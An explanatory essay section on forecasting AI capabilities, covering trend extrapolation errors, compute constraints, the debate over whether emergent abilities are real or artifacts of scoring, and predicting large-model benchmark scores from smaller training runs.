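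Most of the methods that will produce next year's models are already in use. A new idea has to work in small experiments and then in a full training run, and the company still has to test and release the resulting model. Few ideas can go through all of this within a year, but many can within ten years.

Farmer and Lafond's random walk makes it possible to say how fast the error should grow. If the shocks are independent,

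expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical shock in one year, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from getting the slope of the trend slightly wrong, which adds the same error for every year of the forecast. The second term is small at first but becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

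Here are the typical errors for a benchmark forecast of 50%, if the typical yearly shock is 0.2 logits:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 32 |

The shock size is invented, and the errors would be larger if AI's good and bad years came in runs. The right-hand column is relevant because general measures began rising faster in 2024, so a forecaster may not trust older data. Leaving that data out adds almost no error to a forecast one year ahead.

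A shorter horizon makes a forecast more accurate but not necessarily more useful. If a model scores 50% and gains one logit a year, its expected gain over one month is 2 points. A trend forecast is typically off by 1.5 points over that month, and a forecast of no change by about 2.5. Over a year, the expected gain is 23 points. The trend forecast is typically off by 4 or 5 points, while a forecast of no change is off by more than 20. Extending the trend is most useful at horizons of around a year or two, when progress is much larger than the noise but there hasn't been time for many surprises.

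Reasoning models are a good test of the claim that a year leaves little room for surprise. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. *AI in 2030* notes that many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of compute while answering, and that the training method worked only once models had become good enough. Researchers could therefore expect such a method without knowing when it would work or how much it would add, and the report accepts that breakthroughs of this kind are inherently hard to predict. A company may also use a method for months before outsiders hear of it.

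### What could break the trend

Popper's warning that a trend can stop when its conditions change applies to benchmark scores too. For example, part of their rise may come from developers training models specifically for popular benchmarks. Forecasts of the scores can still hold if developers keep doing this, but such training makes the scores overstate what models can do elsewhere, and scores could fall below the trend when new benchmarks replace the old ones. *AI in 2030* replies that developers also trained for earlier benchmarks, and that high scores on them still came with real improvements. That seems a reasonable defence of forecasts of the general direction, but not of exact scores.

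Growth in the inputs can't continue forever either. Developers have increased compute partly by lengthening training runs, which have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five. In the earlier example, the general measure would gain about 8 points instead of 10. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

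The supply of chips is a bigger constraint. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the two largest developers have 20% of the world's AI compute and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, they'll have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that they can't grow faster than the total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI were dramatically accelerating the economy.

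So far the largest developers are still pulling ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company's building plans as a test case and concludes that a lack of money probably won't be the immediate obstacle. These limits are serious for a forecast about 2030 but matter much less for one about next year, because they take effect gradually and people can see them coming.

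A speed-up could be much more abrupt. AI systems are already good at coding and mathematics, which make up a lot of AI research. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research, which produces better systems. It suggests that this could pack three to five years of progress into less than one.

The effect on a forecast depends on how strong the loop is. If the best model scores 10% on a benchmark and is expected to gain one logit over the next year, the forecast is 23%. If AI assistance makes progress 20% faster than the trend, the score will be 27%, and few people would call the forecast a failure. If three to five years of progress at the trend rate happen in that year, the score will be between 69% and 94%. Forecasters can in principle watch for such an acceleration. Sarma and colleagues consider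 the degree to which AI systems accelerate AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden break, but only the AI companies are well placed to measure it.

Another objection is that extending trends directs attention to the wrong tasks. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a bad guide for tasks it can't do at all. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. Even careful extrapolation from that table would have missed most of what mattered nine years later.

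Erdil prefers to start with how hard a task is in principle. The human brain shows that about 10^15 operations per second, and about 10^24 operations of learning by the age of 30, are enough to do everything people do. AI developers already have that much compute, so they lack only algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution found those algorithms using at most about 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that the compute developers need for their own search lies between what they have already used, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and evolution's maximum, with every power of ten equally likely. He expects the total they have used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of those powers of ten and gives them around a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers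 can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

This method is better than the brain comparisons that Armstrong and Sotala criticized, because it allows for the ideas that are still missing. But the result depends heavily on treating every power of ten as equally likely, and there's little evidence for that. The method is more useful for showing that a score of zero today is no reason to expect a low score in ten years.

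Erdil's objection has less force against forecasts of a year or so. He directs it at predictions more than a few years ahead, and *AI in 2030* likewise says that a benchmark must already show some progress before anyone can extend its trend. This is a problem for general measures because their makers keep adding new benchmarks, many so hard that current models score close to zero. Those additions make little difference to a broad index over one year, but they could make up most of it over five or ten.

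## Experiments on single tasks: do abilities appear without warning?

If a modest increase in size can take models straight from guessing to real competence, the ability appears in their scores without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence that this happens, with dozens of examples gathered from published results.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Scores stay at the level of random guessing as training compute increases, then rise well above it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

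Many of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question that the model answers without further training.

| Task | Model family | Training compute at which scores left chance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
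| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

Word in Context is the most useful of these tasks for judging predictions, because people had tried to explain why models failed at it before any succeeded. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than that. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model, later beat chance without such a change. The version that succeeded took only about ten times as much compute to train as the next smaller PaLM, so even a short-range forecast could have missed the improvement.

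Some techniques also start to work only at large scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Anyone who had tested the idea only on smaller models would have had good reason to drop it.

But the definition is easy to meet, because even smooth improvement counts as emergence if the models compared differ enough in size. Wei and colleagues also date the emergence of three-digit addition to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 8%. That score was itself a warning of the jump to 80%.

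Wei and colleagues also stress that the thresholds aren't fixed. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, a benchmark with many contributors, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance. GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, had not, even though both had more than twice as many parameters and used more compute. Better training text may be part of the reason. A forecaster who knew exactly when one company's models acquired an ability could still be wrong about another company's.

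### Does one improvement predict the next?

Wei and colleagues looked for tasks on which scores had jumped. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead tested a simple forecasting rule on every task for which it had scores. If some tasks are easier to learn than others, tasks with large gains from a small to a medium model should also have large gains from the medium model to a large one. The post checked whether the two gains were correlated across tasks.

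A task's gain from one increase in model size mostly didn't predict its gain from the next. For Gopher, the gain up to the 7-billion-parameter model had no correlation with the gain from there to 280 billion, either on BIG-Bench tasks or on the subjects within MMLU. Among the smallest Gopher models, the correlation was negative. Gains within the Gopher family didn't predict the gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04).

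It's tempting to conclude that progress on a task is random. But if the scores were nothing but noise, the correlation would be negative, as the author pointed out. Call the three scores S, M and L, for the small, medium and large models:

first gain = M − S

second gain = L − M

The medium model's score, M, is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so if M is high by chance on a task, the first gain looks too big and the second too small.

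Differences between tasks raise the correlation. If some tasks gain 5 points at each step and others gain 25, the tasks with a large first gain also have a large second gain.

Suppose each task has its own true gain, which is the same at both steps and varies across tasks with variance u. Suppose each score also contains independent noise with variance v. The covariance of the two gains is u − v, and each gain has variance u + 2v, so

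correlation = (u − v)/(u + 2v)

| Spread of true gains, compared with the noise | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No spread, so every task truly gains the same | −0.5 |
| Half as large | −0.33 |
| Equal | 0 |
| Twice as large | 0.5 |
| Three times as large | 0.73 |

A correlation of zero can therefore mean that tasks really do differ, by about as much as the noise. The noise could easily be that large, because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will typically score about 4 percentage points above or below 25%.

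The author thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel in every comparison, but they don't need to cancel exactly. In this simple model, R² is 0.04 or lower whenever the spread of true gains is between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the noise. With around 60 tasks, chance alone also typically shifts the correlation by about 0.13.

Several people in the replies suggested another explanation, that performance on each task follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. Gopher's last step was a 40-fold increase in size, and performance on a task might rise from its floor to its ceiling within a much smaller range. If so, the medium model would already have reached the ceiling on some tasks, leaving nothing to gain, while on others it would still have been at the floor, with no sign of when performance would rise. Only tasks on which the medium model was partway up the curve would show gains at both steps.

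If every task followed its own sigmoid without noise, converting the scores to logits would reveal each task's steady rate of improvement. The author tried this with Gopher and still found no correlation. That is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but Gopher was a poor test because its models with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on MMLU, and logits can't recover information that the scores don't contain.

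Another reply pointed out that the number of tasks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the points on one of these graphs come from the same three models. If the medium model's training went unusually well or badly, that would affect many tasks together, and adding more tasks wouldn't correct for that.

Scores could still be predictable even if the true correlation between successive gains were zero. Suppose every task gains 20 points at each step, and each score has 2 points of noise. Adding 20 to the latest score would predict the next one to within about 3 points, yet the correlation between gains would be −0.5. The test measures only whether past gains help predict which tasks will gain more than others. For these models they helped very little, which is a problem for forecasting a single task from two or three data points, but not for forecasting the average.

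### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and it scores a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

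For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Cutting the average number of wrong tokens from five to two is a lot of progress, but it raises the score only from 0.1% to 11%. On a test of 100 questions, a model that averages five wrong tokens would most likely score zero and seem unable to do the task at all. Cutting the average by just another one and a half tokens then raises the score from 11% to 60%.

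Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer as entirely right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens would need correcting in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers entirely right than chance would explain.

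Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the BIG-Bench results that an earlier list had labelled emergent. More than 92% of them appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. Both ignore partial progress. For LaMDA, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

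Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created a jump by changing how they scored small image-recognition networks. These networks get steadily better at classifying images as they grow. When a network got credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly, the steady improvement turned into what looked like an emergent ability.

The paper says that it doesn't rule out real emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the reported ones are artifacts of scoring. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The experiments support the paper's narrower claim.

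The jump is real whatever its cause, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But a forecaster can still predict the jump by extending the smooth trend in per-token accuracy and converting the result into the score that people care about.

However, converting per-token accuracy into a task score magnifies errors. If the forecast per-token accuracy is 0.95 and the true value could be 0.01 higher or lower, the score on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 54% to 66%. On a 100-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the score from 13% to 37%. Predicting scores on long tasks therefore requires very precise forecasts of per-token accuracy.

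The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Errors often cluster, as when a model that can't carry digits gets several digits wrong in one sum but none in sums that don't need carrying. If errors clustered completely, a model with 90% per-token accuracy would get 90% of its answers entirely right rather than 35%. A forecaster therefore needs to measure how errors cluster and assume that larger models follow the same pattern.

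Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They measured loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell while the scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that several of their examples were classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit for long answers can't explain the sudden rise.

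### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the argument about metrics fully explained emergence away. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged that argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. They plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size.

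Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

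Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring caused the threshold by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability models gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They used only all-or-nothing scoring on GSM8K, so the evidence there is weaker.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't real progress on the task. With four options that are right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, though neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned anything about which option is right.

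They think the same problem affects the LaMDA results of Schaeffer and colleagues. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA beat chance on the four tasks, which would look like emergence again. However, this estimate relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier scores.

A threshold in loss makes forecasting easier in one way, because developers can predict loss well. Once they know the threshold for a task, they can predict how large a model must be to cross it. A small model trained on far more text should reach the same loss as a larger one, so it could provide an early test.

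The threshold is hard to find before any model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these scored close to chance on all four benchmarks. Someone with only those models could not have told from the scores that the abilities were coming.

A threshold shared by many tasks would help with prediction. These four tasks appeared to share one, but they are two kinds of task, each in two languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four different kinds would be. The loss threshold of 2.2 also can't be applied to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

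This result is less alarming than the word "emergence" might suggest, because the scores climbed gradually once they were above chance. A forecaster would have no warning of the first few points but some warning of the later gains.

### Wrong answers matter too

Even above the threshold, multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer and a larger group of researchers investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

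ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions. For about 90% of them, the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next, had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to about 40%.

A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If it divides the rest evenly among three wrong options, they get 20% each and the model answers correctly, but if one wrong option gets 50%, the model answers incorrectly.

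A model can improve on the first measure and still go from right to wrong. Suppose a small model gives 2% probability to the right option, 1% to the most plausible wrong one, and the rest to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the two options 10% and 12%. It has learned which answers are plausible faster than it has learned which one is true. In the data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

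Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may change nothing or may push the second option above the right one, so the average probability of the wrong options isn't enough. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

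This weakens the 2023 advice from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting. The Brier score was one of their main examples, but the later work found that it doesn't restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A smoother metric can therefore remove an artificial jump without making the score easy to predict. This fits with the finding by Lourie and colleagues that fewer than half of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably.

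Scaling laws predict the probability of right answers well, but a good forecast of that probability doesn't automatically give a good forecast of the score. Forecasters could still extend the trend in accuracy directly.

### Luck in training

The most important later finding is that chance in training can affect whether an ability appears suddenly. A number called the random seed determines the model's random initial parameters and usually the order in which it sees the training text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their seeds and found that some seeds produced smooth improvement with size while others produced a sudden jump.

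They attribute this to variation between training runs. On some tasks, most runs either learn the task or fail, with few in between. The share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, but someone who trains only one model at each size can see an abrupt switch from failure to success.

Here is an invented example in which a successful run scores 90% and an unsuccessful one scores 10%:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | One developer's single runs | Another developer's single runs |
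|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Fourth | 80% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Largest | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Both developers see an ability appear suddenly, each at a different model size. But the average over many runs rises smoothly, so both could be seeing the same gradual process.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in multiple-choice questions, in learning grammatical rules, and in artificial tasks with longer inputs than those in training. It persisted when they measured performance by a continuous loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. There may also be a real threshold, because the split into two groups sometimes appeared abruptly at a certain model size, though this size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

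This limits how accurate a forecast of one model's score can be. For the third size in the example, someone who knew everything except the seed would have to give the model a 50% chance of scoring 90% and a 50% chance of scoring 10%. A forecast of 50% would match the average score but miss the score of every run by 40 points. The sensible forecast is a probability of success, but a single training run isn't enough to check it properly.

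Training a small model many times could also give earlier warning. If 5% of runs succeed at the smallest size, a single run will usually fail, but 50 runs have a 92% chance of including at least one success. Developers can afford to train a small model 50 times, though not a large one. This would work only for abilities that small models sometimes acquire, and it would probably be less useful if the largest models varied less between runs.

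Zhao and colleagues' result means that some of the jumps in the graphs that started the argument may be due to luck in training, because those graphs generally show only one model at each size. In the LessWrong test, too, an unusually good or bad training run would have affected the gains on either side of it.

### What remains in dispute

Most of this evidence comes from models that are several years old, and current systems easily solve three-digit addition and most MMLU questions. Developers also do much more training after pretraining than they did in 2022. Du and colleagues acknowledge that extra training on following instructions can improve results on MMLU and GSM8K. Because this training can improve an ability without changing the pretraining loss, a threshold measured before it may not apply afterward.

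Recent work hasn't settled whether the remaining jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats their suddenness as contested and describes the disagreement much as it stood in 2023. Some researchers compare the jumps to phase transitions, such as water freezing, where a small change in conditions produces a different state. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes discontinuities in very small models and argues that they parallel the jumps in large ones. If the parallel is real, researchers could study the jumps more cheaply in small models, but a similar shape on a graph doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

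*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) looked at tasks that require combining several pieces of information from a text. Its results are consistent with phase transitions, but it covers too few models to be conclusive. To tell a real threshold from a steep curve or a lucky run, researchers would need many closely spaced model sizes, several training runs with different random seeds at each size, and enough questions to measure scores near chance. That is feasible for small models, but at the largest sizes even a second training run would be extremely expensive.

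## Predicting a large model from smaller ones trained the same way

Prediction has the best chance of working when a developer trains a series of small models in the same way as a planned large one, because the models then differ only in size and amount of training text. The usual method is to predict the large model's loss first, then convert the loss into a benchmark score.

### Loss first, then the score

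In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size. They used these to predict, one task at a time, the scores of two models from the openly published OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

For the loss, they used the Chinchilla formula, but applied it to "task loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the right answers to a benchmark's questions:

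task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted the five constants separately for each task, then predicted the large model's task loss by plugging in its number of parameters, N, and number of training tokens, D.

For the score, they fitted a sigmoid:

score = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. The score rises as the loss falls, most steeply around L₀, and k sets the steepness. Putting the predicted task loss into this curve gives the predicted score.

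Bhagia and colleagues also tried fitting the score directly against N and D. Their average error was more than 30 points for both large models, compared with about 4 points when they predicted the loss first. Predicting the loss first probably worked better partly because it let them use more data. A model passes through a wide range of losses while it trains, and its developer can test a saved copy at any point, so Bhagia and colleagues could fit the curve relating score to loss with about 1,400 data points from only 16 models.

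Meta had already used a version of this method for its 405-billion-parameter model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). As Bhagia and colleagues explain, Meta's researchers related training compute to the loss on the right answers, then related that loss to accuracy. They did this for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, so we can't tell from their result how often the method works.

### How the errors combine

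Let f be the fitted score curve, L̂ the predicted loss and L the loss that the large model actually reaches. The error in the predicted score is

f(L̂) − actual score = [f(L̂) − f(L)] + [f(L) − actual score]

The first bracket is the error from predicting the wrong loss. The second is the error that would remain even with a perfect prediction of the loss, because the score curve itself is wrong. The two errors can add up or cancel.

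Bhagia and colleagues measured both kinds of error for the 7-billion-parameter model. All eight tasks in the table are multiple-choice, and each error is a percentage of the true value.

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in score, given the true loss | Error in score, using the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
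| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the score curve gave too low a score even for the true loss, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, the errors partly cancelled and the final prediction was more accurate than the one made from the true loss, which shows that a small final error can be partly luck.

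An error in predicted loss changes the predicted score most where the score curve is steep. Suppose scores on a task run from 25% to 100%, with L₀ = 1 and k = 5. If the true loss is 1.0 and the predicted loss is 5% too high, the predicted score is about 5 points too low. If the true loss is 0.5, the same percentage error lowers the predicted score by less than 1 point, because the curve is nearly flat there. Errors in predicted loss therefore matter most on tasks the model has partly mastered, which are often the tasks people most want to forecast.

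A developer can get some warning of which predictions will be bad. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten saved copies of the largest of their small models. Across ten tasks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the score curve on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.86 on the 13-billion-parameter model. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the check takes almost no computation and doesn't require the large model.

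It's harder to know in advance how to fix a bad prediction. Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text cut the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5.0%. The researchers could tell which loss suited which task only because they already had the large models' scores.

The format of the questions also made performance easier to predict. Bhagia and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model assigned a higher probability to the text of the right option than to that of any other. In the more common format, the model is given all the options labelled with letters and has to pick a letter. Models can't do that reliably until they have several billion parameters, so the small models would have been a much worse guide to scores in this format.

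### Predictions checked on larger runs

Gadre and colleagues also went through the loss to predict their average error rate. They used loss on general web text and an exponential curve:

average error rate = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here are their results, those of Bhagia and colleagues, and OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4. OpenAI measured the gap in compute from the largest of its small models, while the other two teams measured it from all their small models combined.

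| What was predicted | Gap in compute | Error | Made before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code | at least 10,000-fold | small, but shown only on a graph | Yes, shortly after training began |
| GPT-4's results on parts of HumanEval | at least 1,000-fold | small for five of six groups of problems, with one shown on a graph | Yes, before training ended |
| Loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model (Gadre) | 300-fold | 0.7% | No, a back-test |
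| Average error rate over 17 tasks, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters (Gadre) | over 20-fold | 0.05% to 3.6% | No, a back-test |
| Scores on eight separate tasks, 7 and 13 billion parameters (Bhagia) | about 30-fold and 75-fold | 4 points on average | No, a back-test |

Developers can predict a large model's loss from much smaller training runs than they need to predict its benchmark scores. Gadre and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours of small training runs to predict the loss, but about 1,000 to predict the average error rate. They could fit the loss formula using models with up to 0.4 billion parameters, but had to include a model with 1.4 billion to fit the curve from loss to error rate.

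The two teams that predicted scores had very different errors on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event. Gadre and colleagues missed by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text, while Bhagia and colleagues missed by 1.4% and 2.5%. Part of the difference arises because Gadre and colleagues expressed the miss as a share of the model's error rate, and Bhagia and colleagues expressed it as a share of accuracy. If a model gets 80% of questions right and the forecast was 78%, the miss is 10% of the error rate but 2.5% of the accuracy. That probably can't explain the whole difference, and the choice of loss doesn't seem to explain the rest. When Bhagia and colleagues switched to loss on web text, their HellaSwag error for the smaller model rose only to 4.5%. The shape of the curve and the number of data points may have mattered more.

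The largest model in these back-tests had 13 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues also used the same small models to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the errors were larger but mostly affected the same kinds of tasks. All of the target models had only been pretrained, so we can learn little from these results about scores after the further training that developers do before release.

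### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's predictions are the most impressive on the list because the gap between its small models and GPT-4 was so large and because it made them before the result existed. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to its small models and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

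HumanEval was harder because small models almost never solve some of the problems. OpenAI didn't try to predict the usual score. It worked with the pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and found that this relation held approximately:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a thousandth of the large model's compute, and shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. Its values are then 4, 2.8, 1.96 and 1.37, and the typical pass rate rises from about 2% to 6%, 14% and 25%. A developer who tests the small model with one attempt per problem would see it fail nearly every problem. With thousands of attempts, the developer can measure the 2% pass rate accurately and extend the curve.

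This method requires at least an occasional success from the smaller models. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. A new ability would be most surprising on the excluded problems, so the test doesn't cover the cases that worry people most.

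An average of logarithms is also different from an average score. If a model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 100%, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Correctly predicting the average logarithm therefore doesn't determine the average pass rate. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval as a whole, and OpenAI didn't publish a prediction for that figure.

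OpenAI also described a task on which the trend reversed. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this can happen when a wrong answer is a more likely continuation of the text than the right one, because larger models are better at learning which continuations are likely.

The task was Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must answer whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question breaks this pattern. For example, someone might take and win a bet that had a 10% chance of winning $20 and a 90% chance of losing $10. The expected result is a loss of $7, so the right answer is no, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will answer yes.

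Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. A plausible explanation is that models learn to spot the misleading pattern before they learn to work out the odds. If so, the scores of small models contain no sign of the recovery.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of this work concerns pretraining, but developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning as well. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether its results are predictable. They fitted this curve to the share of attempts that succeed:

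R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is the usual sigmoid with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then extended it to 100,000. They did the same for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. In both cases the later results closely followed the curve. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 2 percentage points.

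This is a much easier prediction than OpenAI's. Khatri and colleagues fitted each model separately and predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, over a two- or threefold increase in compute. They don't give a formula for predicting a larger model's curve from a smaller one's, and leave that to future work.

A factor of two in compute can also make little difference to performance on a sigmoid. If B is 2, close to one of their fitted values, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. Predicting the effect of a doubling is a real test from C_mid but not from four times C_mid, where a forecast of no change would be nearly as good.

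The method seems more useful for choosing between training recipes. Some recipes that look better early on have lower ceilings, and the developer can see this from the fitted curve before paying for the full run. But the ceiling can depend on technical details. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast made before someone found that fix would have been 9 points too low. The predictions also apply only to stable recipes, and some of the recipes tested broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

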